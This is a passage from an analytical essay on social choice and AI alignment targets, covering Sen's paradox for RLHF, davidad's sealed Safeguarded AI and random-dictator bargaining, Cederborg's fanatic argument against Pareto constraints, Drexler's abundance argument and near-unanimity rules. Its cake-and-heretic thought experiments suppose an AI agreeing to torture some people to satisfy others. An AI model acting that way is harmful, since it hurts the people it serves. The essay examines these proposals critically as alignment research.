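Mishra concludes that any AI built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. This also goes further than Sen's theorem, which shows only that no rule can satisfy its conditions for all possible preferences. The theorem applies to small groups too. A model built just for Prude and Lewd, a group of two, would face the full problem. Building a model for a narrow group helps only if its members want similar things or aren't nosy about each other.

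### Whose sphere a model's answer belongs to

Mishra describes the reinforcers as deciding whether to reveal their own political views, which would be a personal matter. But a model's answer doesn't reveal who ranked it during training, and it goes to the public. In this respect it resembles state surveillance, which *Single-crossing dominance* gives as an example of a matter that minimal liberalism doesn't suit.

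The rankings collected in RLHF are usually not about the reinforcers' own lives. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, developers typically ask whether an output is good of its kind, for example whether it is truthful or harmless. If we apply the Borda count to Mishra's rankings, the neutral output wins with 3 points, against 2 for the denial and 1 for the accusation. This result overrides B's supposed right to have the model deny that the party is fascist, but B does not seem to have lost anything that was B's to decide.

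Some people have a personal claim on what a model produces. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto over a model that copies their stories, even if most users would enjoy the copies. The claim comes from having written the story, so someone who merely has an opinion about it doesn't share the claim.

A user also has some claim over a private conversation, which makes Mishra's classroom example more convincing. In it, a student doesn't want an assistant to use language the student finds racist. Yet a single model can respect many such wishes at once, because its observations can include who is asking and what they have said they want. The assistant can then speak differently to different students.

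Sen's conflict can still arise if users care about each other's conversations. Suppose Alice wants her assistant to call party X fascist, and Bob wants his to deny it. Each also wants the other to hear the answer they prefer, and values that at 2, compared with 1 for hearing it themselves. Each user then gains 1 if both get the answers they want, but 2 if Alice hears the denial and Bob hears the accusation. A Pareto-optimal AI therefore can't give both users the answers they want. If it treats them equally, it gives each the answer that the other wants them to hear.

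Separate models for Alice's group and Bob's group would avoid this by giving each user the answer they want. Mishra's proposal would then give up Pareto-optimality to protect personal spheres. That may well be the right choice, but it doesn't avoid the conflict between the two.

### Sen's theorem in AI research since 2025

Several works from 2026 mention Sen's theorem in connection with AI, but they don't use it to prove anything new about shared systems. In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) cite it in arguing that no language model can be morally aligned with everyone. Their own propositions concern groups that classify actions as acceptable or unacceptable, and they conclude that if two groups disagree about an action, no policy can satisfy both. As stated, this doesn't follow, because both groups may accept some other action.

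The conclusion does hold under their stronger assumption that each group accepts only one action and no two groups accept the same one. They also consider groups that give partial approval. Suppose four groups each score their own favourite answer 1 and the other three 0.1, and each requires an average score of at least 0.4. A model that gives the four answers equally often averages 0.325 with every group, and so satisfies none of them. This is a drawback of averaging, but it has little to do with Sen's theorem, because no group is meant to have the final say over any particular matter.

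*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses Sen's theorem as an analogy. The paper is about ranking the data features that machine learning models rely on, when different models produce different rankings. It likens the models to people whose rights to determine the ranking conflict. This conflict seems closer to Gibbard's clash between two people's rights over their bedroom walls than to Sen's clash between rights and unanimity.

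Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, cites Sen's theorem among the reasons for including rights in an account of welfare. Perrier studies when markets remain efficient if AI systems trade on people's behalf or have interests of their own, and calls a state of the economy efficient if no feasible alternative makes someone better off and nobody worse off while leaving protected rights unchanged. Under this definition, an AI can't justify removing someone's protected right on the grounds that everyone would gain.

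However, holding rights fixed may not be enough to reconcile Prude and Lewd. Even when each has his own copy of the book, both would prefer that Prude read it rather than Lewd, and that outcome could occur without either man losing his right to decide. Whether Perrier's definition excludes that outcome depends on whether the right protects only the freedom to choose or also the result of the choice.

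## Requiring an improvement on a baseline, and when no improvement exists

Requiring every policy to be a Pareto improvement on some baseline gives each principal a veto. If the baseline is that Alice and Bob fight over the cake, and the fight is worth 10 to each, the robot may not do anything that leaves either with less than 10, no matter how much the other would gain.

A principal can veto an outcome because of anything they care about, including what other people do. Suppose that without a robot, neither Prude nor Lewd would read the book. This is Prude's favourite outcome, so he would veto the other two, and no Pareto improvement exists. If Lewd would have read the book without the robot, the only Pareto improvement is for Prude to read it instead.

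Every person an AI serves has a veto, so each additional person makes it harder to find a policy that no one will veto. Some researchers have nevertheless considered this requirement for an AI that would serve everyone on Earth.

### Bargaining from a random dictator

In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), the AI researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple outlines an approach called Safeguarded AI. Developers would keep a very capable AI in a sealed computer system and use it only to produce plans for limited tasks, such as preventing a catastrophe or supplying clean water. Each plan would need a proof, checkable by software, that it met an agreed specification.

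The last of the thirteen problems on the list is about ethics. davidad thinks developers are obliged to propose plans that are "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens", judged both by the citizens' own preferences and by an impersonal standard of well-being. There is also a practical reason to do so, because the engineers and governments involved need to feel good about the work and cooperate without hiding their goals from each other.

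To find such plans, davidad would let all the parties submit their own world models and specifications, and then look for the Nash bargaining solution relative to a random dictator. A random dictator is a lottery that picks one party, after which the AI does whatever that party likes best. The lottery is only the fallback against which the parties measure their gains, so nobody needs to hold it. Nash's solution is the plan with the highest product of those gains.

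For Alice and Bob, the lottery is the coin toss for the whole cake, worth 15 to each. Splitting the cake gives each a gain of 5, so the product of their gains is 25, and no other policy has a higher product. Multiplying the gains favours balance, because a policy that leaves one party with no gain scores zero. It also avoids having to compare Alice's units of utility with Bob's. If we multiply all her utilities by ten, every policy's product becomes ten times as large, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

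The lottery also seems fair, since a rich or well-armed party has no better chance of winning it than anyone else.

### What the lottery gives to people who want to do harm

Thomas Cederborg had already found a serious flaw in this kind of lottery when he examined a version of CEV. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference article on Yudkowsky's proposal, mentions a "parliamentary model" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom devised for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. In parliamentary CEV, every human has a delegate who represents what that person would want after extrapolation. The delegates negotiate and vote as though a lottery among the votes would decide the outcome, although it won't. This gives majorities a reason to compromise. Without it, a 51 percent majority that agreed about everything could have the AI do whatever they liked to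 the other 49 percent.

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) describes a case in which a tiny group of fanatics regards everyone else as heretics and wants the AI to hurt them as much as possible. The fanatics' delegates will vote for the maximum punishment unless they get a better offer. The heretics' delegates must act as though those few votes might win, so they offer to vote for a lesser punishment.

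Suppose the fanatics have one vote in a million. The heretics will then accept a guaranteed punishment if it is less than about a millionth as bad as the maximum, so the fanatics can demand more as the maximum gets worse. If a sufficiently clever AI could devise something a million times worse than any suffering in history, the heretics would accept a punishment almost as bad as the worst suffering in history.

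Yudkowsky agreed, and added a calculation to Arbital in 2023. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if every other possible dictator would create heaven for all, an ordinary person's expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. This is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the 1 percent can demand the entire future in return for leaving everyone else alone. Yudkowsky concluded that this was more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the baseline for bargaining.

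In a comment on davidad's list, Cederborg pointed out that the same problem affects Nash bargaining. Another commenter, discussing Cederborg's later essay *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), gave an example that lets us calculate the effect. Nine heretics and one fanatic have a cake each, and an AI can bake twenty more and torture the heretics. A heretic's utility is the number of new cakes they get minus the torture they suffer. The fanatic's utility is the number of new cakes he gets, plus the heretics' torture, minus the new cakes that go to heretics.

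The commenter set no limit on the torture, so suppose the AI can inflict up to 100 units on each heretic. A heretic who won the lottery would take all twenty cakes. If the fanatic won, he would take the cakes and have every heretic tortured to the limit. Each heretic therefore expects 0.1 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = −8 from the lottery, and the fanatic expects 0.1 × 920 − 0.9 × 20 = 74. The fanatic can get at most 20 without torture, so every torture-free plan is worse for him than the lottery.

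Under Nash bargaining, the fanatic gets all the cake and each heretic suffers 6.2 units of torture. Everyone gains 1.8 compared with the lottery, but every heretic is worse off than if the AI didn't exist. If the AI could inflict 1,000 units on each heretic instead of 100, the agreed amount of torture would rise to 96.2 units each.

Other bargaining methods have a similar weakness. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by the pseudonymous Diffractor, examines a method that assumes each side will try to maximise its lead over the other if talks fail. Someone who acquires a weapon can then demand $500 from an opponent who would pay $1,000 to avoid its use. Diffractor suggests assuming instead that each side will do what is best for itself, so that nobody includes a threat just to frighten the other. This would help against bluffers, but not against Cederborg's fanatics, who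 value torturing the heretics for its own sake and would do it if the talks failed.

Threats can do great damage if someone carries them out, whether or not they were sincere. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025) warns that unless something prevents threats, the future could lose much of its value or even be worse than nothing.

davidad replied to Cederborg that the dictator would not have a free choice. Whoever won the lottery would choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Torturing heretics is not such an improvement, because it leaves them worse off than they would be in that world. So davidad's proposal has two baselines. The world without superintelligence determines which plans are allowed, and the lottery is the fallback when the parties bargain over them.

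### Cederborg's argument that no plan is allowed

Cederborg accepted that this protects the heretics from torture, but argued that it also rules out everything else. He imagines a fanatic who takes morality very seriously, and a man called Dave, whom the fanatic considers a heretic. The argument has four premises:

1. The fanatic believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and that an AI which fails to do so is unethical.
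2. He would rather have no powerful AI than let an unethical one determine the fate of the world, whatever he got in return.
3. Dave would rather have no powerful AI than have one punish him, whatever he got in return.
4. Any powerful AI either punishes Dave or doesn't.

It follows that every powerful AI is worse for either Dave or the fanatic than having no powerful AI, so no powerful AI is a Pareto improvement. The argument is valid however many options the AI has, because a larger choice of plans doesn't help if one person insists on something that another refuses.

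The fanatic objects to living in a world whose fate depends on an AI that neglects its duty to punish heretics. This is more than an objection to heretics going unpunished, which would also happen if there were no AI. Offering him more cake doesn't meet his objection, because the AI would still be neglecting that duty.

Cederborg thinks each part of this outlook is quite common. Many people would think very badly of someone who saw a serious crime and could safely have called the police but didn't. Many say heretics deserve to burn in hell, and at least some of them mean it. Many also care about who holds power, not only what they do with it. Few combine all three attitudes as rigidly as the fanatic does, but with eight billion principals, an outlook shared by one in a billion still produces eight vetoes.

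The commenter who invented the cake example tried to restate the fanatic's morality as a set of general rules, including that no amount of good can make up for a single forbidden act. Cederborg rejected this version because his fanatic may forgive most wrongs, and may even think that enough compensation can make up for them. The fanatic simply classes any AI that leaves heretics unpunished as unethical, just as someone who has committed murder remains a murderer whatever they do afterwards. Cederborg expects this simple attitude to be more stable than a theory with many parts.

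Another version of the argument has two fanatics, Gregg and Jeff, who disagree about who is a heretic. Each objects to any improvement in a heretic's life, and everybody is a heretic by at least one of their definitions, so at least one of them will veto anything the AI does to make someone's life better. They must be so committed that they would refuse any offer in exchange for their consent, even more influence over the far future. The argument requires only two such people, though Cederborg admits that they must be rare.

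The 2025 essay concludes that requiring Pareto improvements for a large group is not a coherent proposal, because the set of allowed actions is always empty. Calling it incoherent seems too strong, since a rule that forbids everything still has a clear meaning. But the rule is useless unless its designers also specify what the AI should do when nothing is allowed.

davidad's original wording asks only for plans "as close as possible" to Pareto improvements, so it could survive an empty set. Somebody would then have to decide whose objection to override. Cederborg expects attempts to relax the rule in this way to favour people much like the fanatic, and would instead give each person a say over which preferences about them the AI adopts.

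### Nine heretics, one fanatic and twenty cakes

The commenter meant the cake example as an objection to Cederborg's argument. Suppose the AI gives the fanatic eleven of the twenty cakes and each heretic one. Each heretic gains 1. The fanatic gains 11 from his own cakes and loses 9 because of the heretics' cakes, for a net gain of 2. Everyone is better off than without the AI, even though the fanatic dislikes a heretic's cake as much as he likes his own. The commenter expected real people to be in a similar position, because fanatics and heretics already trade with each other.

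davidad's clarified proposal leads to the same result. If the fanatic won the lottery, his favourite permitted plan would be to take all twenty cakes. He would not pay for torture, because the heretic would want a cake for each unit. That would cost him 2, counting the cake he gave up and his annoyance at seeing it go to a heretic, and he would get only 1 back. A heretic who won could take ten cakes and give the fanatic the other ten to make up for it. Before the lottery, then, the fanatic expects 2 and each heretic expects 1, exactly as with the commenter's division. No permitted plan is better for everyone.

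If the fanatic minded the heretics' cakes more, he would get a larger share. This is how the cakes end up if the AI can cut them into pieces of any size:

| Loss to the fanatic from one cake going to a heretic | Cakes for the fanatic | Cakes for each heretic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 9 | 18.2 | 0.2 |
| 99 | 19.82 | 0.02 |

In every row the fanatic ends up 2 better off, because the extra cake only compensates him for what the heretics get. As long as his dislike is finite, the heretics can still have a few crumbs. Even if no amount of cake could make up for a heretic's gain, the AI could make a Pareto improvement by giving him all twenty cakes, since he would be better off and the heretics no worse off. In this example, one person's dislike of other people's gains cannot rule out every improvement, but it can leave the others with almost nothing.

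An objection to the AI itself is different because the AI's existence makes the fanatic worse off whoever gets the cake. Suppose he would need twenty cakes to put up with it. If he gets all twenty, he is as well off as before and nobody has gained. If a heretic gets even a crumb, the fanatic is worse off, so there is no Pareto improvement. If he needed only nineteen, the heretics could share up to half a cake without leaving him worse off. Baking more cakes would overcome an objection worth twenty, but Cederborg's second premise describes an objection that no amount of cake can outweigh.

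The third premise matters just as much. Suppose the fanatic would drop his objection to the AI if it inflicted one unit of torture on each heretic, and the heretics would accept the torture in exchange for cake. With 1.1 cakes each, they would have a net gain of 0.1. The fanatic would get the remaining 10.1 cakes, lose 9.9 because the heretics have cake, and gain 9 from the torture, for a total of 9.2. This is a Pareto improvement, though many people would be uneasy about an AI that arranged it. Cederborg's argument works only if Dave would refuse such a trade.

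The number of fanatics also matters, and the example has only one. Cederborg has two, Gregg and Jeff, who each count the other as a heretic, assuming that neither considers himself one. If the AI can only hand out cake, and each man minds the other getting cake at least as much as he likes getting it himself, the AI can't make either of them better off without making the other worse off. Giving cake to a third person would also upset at least one of them. So Gregg and Jeff can block every improvement without being as immovable as Cederborg supposes. The threshold is the same as for two people who disapprove of each other's habits, and as the group grows, it falls in the same way.

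### Whether extrapolation would change the fanatic's mind

Under CEV, the fanatic's present opinions count only if they would survive extrapolation. Arbital describes someone who wants revenge on another family but could be talked out of it in a long conversation about what revenge does to a civilisation. Another person wants to ban green shoes and believes the motive is kindness, but would reconsider after seeing how much of that motive is bitterness towards people who wear them.

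The commenter thought that the fanatic would change too. Heretics already go unpunished, and he tolerates trade that benefits them, so it is odd that he won't tolerate an AI that also benefits them. If there were no heretics, he would not object to the AI, which suggests that his objection is only a means to some other end. Once everyone knows how the universe works, "heresy" may not mean anything.

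Cederborg replied that learning new facts need not change the fanatic's mind, because the fanatic intrinsically values not having an unethical agent in charge. If extrapolation did make him accept an AI that spares heretics, it would have changed his entire morality in a way he would now find horrifying.

The commenter then gave some rough probabilities, with a warning that they were neither stable nor precise. There was a 20 percent chance that people like the fanatic rule out every Pareto improvement. In the commenter's view, three things could prevent this:

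- There was a 20 percent chance that the fanatic's views would not survive extrapolation, perhaps because there are objective moral truths or because the views turn out to be inconsistent.
- There was a 50 percent chance that some plan would respect his views. For example, the AI could build a successor that is unable to punish Dave and so has no duty to do so, or many AIs of human ability, none of which would determine the fate of the world.
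- There was an 80 percent chance that a parliament of extrapolated minds, with unlimited knowledge and time to think, would find some ingenious solution.

If the three were independent, the chance that all of them fail would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 8 percent. The commenter's overall figure of 20 percent is higher, which would make sense if they are likely to fail together.

Cederborg had an answer to each. Discovering an objective morality would sway the fanatic only if he cared more about following it than about his own values, and Cederborg didn't see what an argument from consistency would add. Cederborg also argued that building a successor that can't punish is morally the same as not punishing, and that filling the world with human-level AIs is itself a way of determining the world's fate.

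The AI would have no reason to look for an ingenious way round the problem, because the Pareto constraint is part of the definition of its goal. Until it has worked out which plans are allowed, it has no aim that would motivate the search. The delegates would receive an empty list of plans. If they could add to the list by clever means, the fanatics' delegates could use the same means to put punishment back on it.

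Cederborg's last answer seems right, and it rules out the possibility that the commenter thought most likely. The case for extrapolation is harder to judge because it depends on whether people's views would change for the same reason. Suppose a million people share the fanatic's outlook and each has a 99.9 percent chance of giving it up, independently of the others. About a thousand would keep it, and one is enough. But if a single discovery would change all their minds, their number makes no difference.

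Some believers want heretics punished only because they think God commands it, and they would lose that reason if they learned there was no such command. Others may want it even without a command, and one such person is enough for Cederborg's argument. With billions of principals, each holding an absolute veto, it seems more likely than not that someone would still object. Designers could look for an extrapolation procedure that makes the fanatic harmless, but Cederborg warns against this because they would have to apply the same procedure to everyone else, with effects that are hard to foresee.

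The commenter later cited survey results in which over 16 percent of people said they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them, and over 20 percent said they would take a punch so that someone they disliked got two. The commenter now agreed that preferences like these make it very likely that no Pareto improvement exists, but the survey doesn't show that. Someone who accepts one punch so that an enemy gets two is willing to trade their own welfare against the enemy's suffering, and might well accept cake instead. The answers also reflect people's preferences before any extrapolation.

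### Measuring from somewhere else

The commenter eventually accepted that if the people include a fanatic like Cederborg's, nothing is a Pareto improvement on a world without superintelligence. Even an AI that does nothing is worse by the fanatic's standards, since it has the power to punish heretics and doesn't use it. The AI also can't restore the baseline, because it can't bring about a world in which nobody built it.

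The commenter therefore proposed changing the baseline to what would happen if the AI existed but never acted. The fanatic then couldn't reject a plan on the grounds that the AI exists, since it exists in the baseline too. If building the AI was a mistake, it has already been made, and the only choice left is what the AI should do next.

Cederborg responded with another fanatic, who agrees with the first except about inactive AIs. This fanatic thinks that something that never acts isn't a person and has no duties, so the new baseline doesn't bother him. But he is bothered by an AI that acts and still spares Dave, which means every plan is again worse than the baseline for either him or Dave. The commenter found this fanatic less convincing than the first and thought the new baseline was an improvement, though not a complete solution.

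With this baseline, if the rule only forbids making someone worse off, doing nothing is always allowed. Doing nothing isn't a Pareto improvement, because nobody gains. It also doesn't keep the world as it is, because the AI's builders or another group would probably try again with a different system.

The term "status quo" is similarly ambiguous. Elsewhere on his list, davidad uses it to mean the future in which no powerful AI takes any action, and he would penalise plans that depart too far from that future. If the baseline is instead how people live today, an AI that does nothing fails as soon as anyone falls ill, even though it did not cause the illness.

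If the baseline is a forecast of what would happen without the AI, a worse forecast gives people less protection. When they can expect a catastrophe, a plan that gives them miserable lives may count as an improvement. Even a terrible baseline doesn't guarantee that an improvement exists. In Cederborg's example, the baseline is an AI that makes everyone feel as if they were on fire for as long as possible. Gregg or Jeff would still veto any relief, because everyone it could help is a heretic to one of them.

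Another possible baseline is an equal share of what the AI can produce. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a similar idea for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Imagined representatives of the theories bargain with each other, and each starts with a share of the person's resources proportional to how likely the person thinks that theory is to be true. If the bargainers are instead people who count equally, each starts with the same share, which is two cakes in the cake example.

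| Baseline | Is nobody worse off if the AI exists but does nothing? | Can an objection to the AI's existence block every plan? |
|---|---|---|
| No powerful AI | only if nobody minds its existence | yes |
| The AI exists but never acts | yes, by definition | no, but an objection to its acting can block every action |
| Today's conditions | no, if anyone's life would get worse anyway | yes |
| Two new cakes each | no, the heretics would each be two cakes short | no, because the AI can always hand out the equal shares |

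If the starting point is equal shares, the fanatic can no longer demand compensation for the heretics' cakes. He gets two cakes like everyone else, but by his own preferences he gains 2 and loses 18, so he ends up 16 worse off than if the AI didn't exist. An equal split therefore gives up the promise that made the veto attractive, that the AI would leave nobody worse off than without it.

Equal shares protect the heretics only if the shares don't include the means to hurt them. Suppose each person gets a tenth of the AI's capacity for torture as well as two cakes. The fanatic will use his tenth to inflict 10 units on each heretic, which leaves the heretics with −8 each and the fanatic with 74. These are the same utilities they could expect from the unrestricted random dictator.

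## Whether abundance or near-unanimity rescues the constraint

A fanatic who wanted nineteen of the twenty cakes for putting up with the AI left the heretics only half a cake between them. If there were 20,000 cakes, they could have almost 10,000. One way to rescue the baseline constraint is therefore to hope that AI will produce enough to buy off almost any objection. Another is to settle for the consent of nearly everyone. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, relies on both in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and in a 2024 essay of the same name.

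### Drexler's argument from abundance

In Drexler's example, two parties, A and B, divide one unit of resources. Suppose each starts with half, and the total then grows either by 50 percent or a thousandfold.

| | 50 percent growth | Thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.75 each | 500 each |
| A takes 90 percent of the total | A 1.35, B 0.15 | A 900, B 100 |
| A takes all the growth | A 1, B 0.5 | A 999.5, B 0.5 |

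Suppose A and B start with equal shares. If the total grows by half and A takes 90 percent of it, B ends up with less than a third of what B had before. If the total grows a thousandfold and A again takes 90 percent, B ends up with 200 times as much as at the start.

When growth is large, A also has less reason to grab a bigger share. Drexler measures utility by the logarithm of resources, so every doubling adds the same amount. In natural logarithms, if resources grow a thousandfold, A gains 6.9 from an equal split and 7.5 from a 90 percent share. If they grow by 50 percent, A gains 0.4 from an equal split and 1.0 from a 90 percent share. Taking the larger share therefore adds less than a tenth to A's gain in the first case, but more than doubles it in the second.

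Drexler writes that "greed brings risk", because B will resist. He gives no odds, but suppose that a failed grab leaves A with the original half unit. After thousandfold growth, A should attempt the grab only if the chance of success is above 92 percent, whereas after 50 percent growth a 41 percent chance is enough.

This depends on what A would get if the grab failed. If A would still get 10 percent of the enlarged total, A needs a 73 percent chance of success for the grab to be worthwhile. That figure stays the same however much the total has grown, because on a logarithmic scale going from half to 90 percent is always worth the same. Drexler concedes the point about logarithms in a footnote, but replies that most people would be far keener to go from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million. That is plausible, but it implies that utility levels off faster than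 a logarithm. If it doesn't, the argument works only where fighting puts the growth itself at risk, as a war between two AI powers might.

The parties must also decide about the whole expansion at once. At 3.5 percent a year, roughly the historical rate Drexler cites, an economy takes 12 years to grow by half and 200 years to grow a thousandfold. Parties that divided the gains every 12 years would face the temptation shown in the table's left-hand column each time.

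Drexler's standard is deliberately approximate. The talk describes futures that "more or less everyone" would prefer. The essay's standard is that almost everyone be better off than now and almost no one worse off. It leaves aside whether any realistic future, with all its upheavals, would be preferable to the present as a whole.

### What more resources can satisfy

Abundance works best for wants that level off. *Stratified Utopia*, an online essay about dividing the universe between different values, calls these wants "mundane" and gives the example of going to parties at the weekend. It suggests that 1 percent of the universe could give people with mundane wants 99 percent of what they want, leaving the distant galaxies to people whose wants grow with the resources available.

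Those people are harder to satisfy. If A's utility equals A's resources, 90 percent of the thousandfold total is worth nearly twice as much as half of it, and a 56 percent chance of success justifies the grab. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that growing wealth makes such wants more important, because people satisfy their other wants first and spend the rest on whatever levels off most slowly, which might be helping others or owning more galaxies. Two groups with such wants can still gain from a deal if the same resources serve both, as when one group wants minds to be blissful and the other wants them to be wise.

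Rank is a different problem, because one person can rise only if another falls. Drexler would leave the ranking as it is, so that billionaires build starships and the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. Nobody loses rank and everybody gets richer, which is a Pareto improvement for people who care about both. But it offers nothing to someone who cares only about overtaking a neighbour. Drexler also admits in the 2024 essay that a desire for power over others remains a problem.

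Some goods are scarce because nobody can make more of them. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal 2025) traces the idea to the economist Fred Hirsch, whose examples include Old Master paintings and beautiful landscapes. When such goods are for sale, they go to the richest bidders. If everyone becomes a thousand times richer, the bids rise and the same people get the paintings. Hirsch also included goods that crowds spoil, such as an undiscovered tourist destination. *Stratified Utopia* points out that believers won't accept a simulation of a sacred site or an equivalent place elsewhere. An AI can leave each of these goods with its present owner, but it can't give one to everybody who wants it.

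Abundance helps least with nosy preferences. More cake doesn't satisfy Prude's wish that Lewd not read the book, and cheaper books would make matters worse. Sending the two men to different planets would help if Prude minds only having a reader of such books next door, but not if he minds Lewd reading them anywhere. Hiding the news from him wouldn't help then either, because he wants Lewd not to read the book, whether or not he hears about it.

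Abundance could still compensate Prude for Lewd's reading. On the logarithmic scale, thousandfold growth adds 6.9 to Prude's utility, so he is better off than today even if the reading lowers it by 6. But if his enjoyment of wealth levels off faster, so that wealth can never add more than 5, no amount of it will compensate him. The diminishing returns that make people less eager to fight over resources therefore also make it harder to compensate people with nosy preferences. And if Forethought is right about what rich people spend their money on, a Prude who has everything else he wants may spend more on stopping Lewd.

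If Prude accepts compensation, he no longer vetoes Lewd's reading as worse than the baseline. But unless wealth changes how the two men rank the outcomes, Pareto-optimality still conflicts with their rights.

### When an offer of money makes things worse

Some people are offended by offers of compensation. For *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All of them opposed the compromises involved. Among the settlers, 46 percent also said that no benefit to their people could justify compromise, as did 54 percent of the students. The researchers called people who held this view moral absolutists.

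The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of a deal. In one experiment, the basic version had Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. The second version added $1,000 a year for ten years for every Palestinian family. In the third, instead of the payment, Israel formally gave up what it regards as its sacred right to the West Bank.

Money reduced opposition among participants who weren't absolutists. Among absolutists, it increased both anger and support for violent resistance, while a symbolic concession by the other side reduced both. Among absolutist students, for example, the concession roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. A more recent review, *What Sustains Wars*, likewise warns that trying to buy off devoted adversaries could backfire.

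The participants were reacting to imaginary deals, and land and sovereignty are not purely nosy concerns. Their responses to symbolic concessions also suggest that even absolutists can be persuaded, though not with money. The findings are still a problem for an AI that hopes to win consent by producing more, because the people most likely to veto a plan may be those whom a bigger offer offends.

### Ninety-nine people out of a hundred

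If some people will never consent, designers could let the AI go ahead when nearly everyone prefers a change. Suppose 100 people are queuing for the robot's help, and the robot may reorder the queue whenever 99 of them would be better off. It sends the person at the front to the back. Everyone else moves up one place, so 99 people approve. The robot can repeat this move with each new queue, and 99 people will approve every time. After 100 moves, the queue is back in its original order.

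If 100 people rank 100 options in rotation, then whichever option the AI chooses, 99 of them prefer the same alternative. Person 1 ranks the options in order from 1 to 100. Person 2 starts with option 2 and puts option 1 last, person 3 starts with option 3 and puts option 2 last, and so on. Everyone except person 2 therefore prefers option 1 to option 2, everyone except person 3 prefers option 2 to option 3, and the pattern continues through option 100, which everyone except person 1 prefers to option 1.

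With 100 people, if each step overrules one person, the shortest possible circle has 100 options. Nobody's own ranking goes in a circle, so the circle has to overrule everybody at least once. If the AI may overrule five people at a time, 20 options are enough, and if it may overrule ten, 10 are enough. A powerful AI will have far more policies than that to choose from.

Blair and Pollak (1982) considered rules that work for any preferences, respect unanimity and compare two options only by how people rank those two. They proved that if there are more options than people, any such rule that never produces a cycle must let somebody veto some of the group's pairwise decisions. As the number of options grows, the share of pairs that some person can veto approaches 100 percent. A rule that treated everyone alike would have to give everyone the same vetoes, which near-unanimity was meant to remove.

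### When nobody objects

A more cautious rule would let 99 people decide only if the remaining person doesn't object. Sakamoto (2024), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, shows that even this rule can produce a cyclic ranking. The paper's axiom, minimal almost weak Pareto, applies to a group of some fixed size. It ranks x above y if everyone but one person prefers x and that person does not prefer y. That person may be indifferent, may be unable to compare the two, or may exist in only one of them.

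In one of Sakamoto's examples, three gifted people could each become a scholar, an artisan or an artist. Each can rank levels of success within a career but cannot compare one career with another.

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Who can't compare it with the next option? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | scholar, middling | artisan, high | artist, low | Person 3 |
| 2 | scholar, low | artisan, middling | scholar, high | Person 1 |
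| 3 | artist, high | artisan, low | scholar, middling | Person 2 |
| 4 | artist, middling | artist, high | scholar, low | Person 3 |
| 5 | artist, low | artist, middling | artist, high | Person 1 |
| 6 | scholar, high | artist, low | artist, middling | Person 2 (next is option 1) |

At every step down the table, two people become less successful in the same career. The third goes from low success in one career to high success in another, and can't say whether that is better. The axiom therefore ranks each option above the next, and option 6 above option 1, which makes the ranking circular. Drexler's looser standard would produce the same circle if an AI used it to rank every pair of options, since it lets almost everyone outvote even people who object.

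Sakamoto considers four ways out, mainly for cases where a person exists in only one of the two options:

- A planner could set an objective level at which a life becomes worth living, and so compare existing with not existing. If the level is low, a vast population of poor people just above it ranks above a smaller, happy one. If it is high, one person at that level ranks above a crowd of people slightly below it whose lives are also good.
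- The planner could go by whether each person would prefer to exist. But nobody can ask future people, and the rule would favour replacing rich people who would rather not exist with poor people who are glad to.
- The planner could leave some options unranked. Sakamoto proves that if the rule also treats people alike and doesn't compare their utilities, everyone gets a kind of veto. One person's absence from an option can then block a change that all the others prefer.
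- Economists often build models in which everyone has the same preferences. This avoids the problem, but the Pareto principle is supposed to respect people who want different things.

An AI that serves only existing people can ignore the puzzles about population, but not the ones about careers. Its designers would have to decide how success as an artist compares with success as a scholar for someone with no opinion on the matter.

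### Who the ignored minority are

In the queue, everyone takes a turn at being overruled, but in real life the same people may lose every time. Suppose one person in a hundred follows an unpopular religion and the other 99 would slightly prefer that this person didn't. Banning the religion would make 99 people a little happier and one person miserable. A strict Pareto constraint would not count the ban as an improvement, but an approximate one would. Forethought gives a similar warning about majority rule, under which a majority could ban something it cares little about but a minority values highly.

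Near-unanimity is attractive because it stops one fanatic from blocking everything that would help 99 heretics, but it also lets 99 fanatics do as they like to one heretic. The rule depends only on how many people object, not on their reasons or how much they stand to lose. Applied to all of humanity, a 99 percent threshold could override the objections of about 80 million people.

A near-unanimity rule also makes Sen's conflict worse. His theorem requires at least two people with rights, and strict unanimity can never overrule a lone dissenter. If the agreement of 99 people out of 100 is enough, a single right causes a contradiction. For example, if you want to sleep on your belly and your 99 neighbours want you to sleep on your back, the rule overrides a choice that your right leaves to you.

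### A single comparison with a fixed baseline

Defenders of the approximate standard can reply that it was never meant to rank every pair of options. Drexler compares possible futures with the present. If an AI compares each policy only with one fixed baseline, its comparisons cannot form a cycle.

Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025) made a comparison of this kind in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*. In spring 2022 they surveyed 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis about peace deals combining changes from a list of eight, including freedom of movement and a new division of water rights. Each participant ranked eight deals and then placed the status quo among them. The researchers used these rankings to estimate how each group valued every change. Of the 256 possible combinations, 55 were better than the status quo for both groups.

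These are group averages, so a deal among the 55 can still leave many individuals worse off, such as settlers who would lose their homes. The method also assumes that people will trade one part of a deal against another, which the absolutists in the earlier experiments said they would not do.

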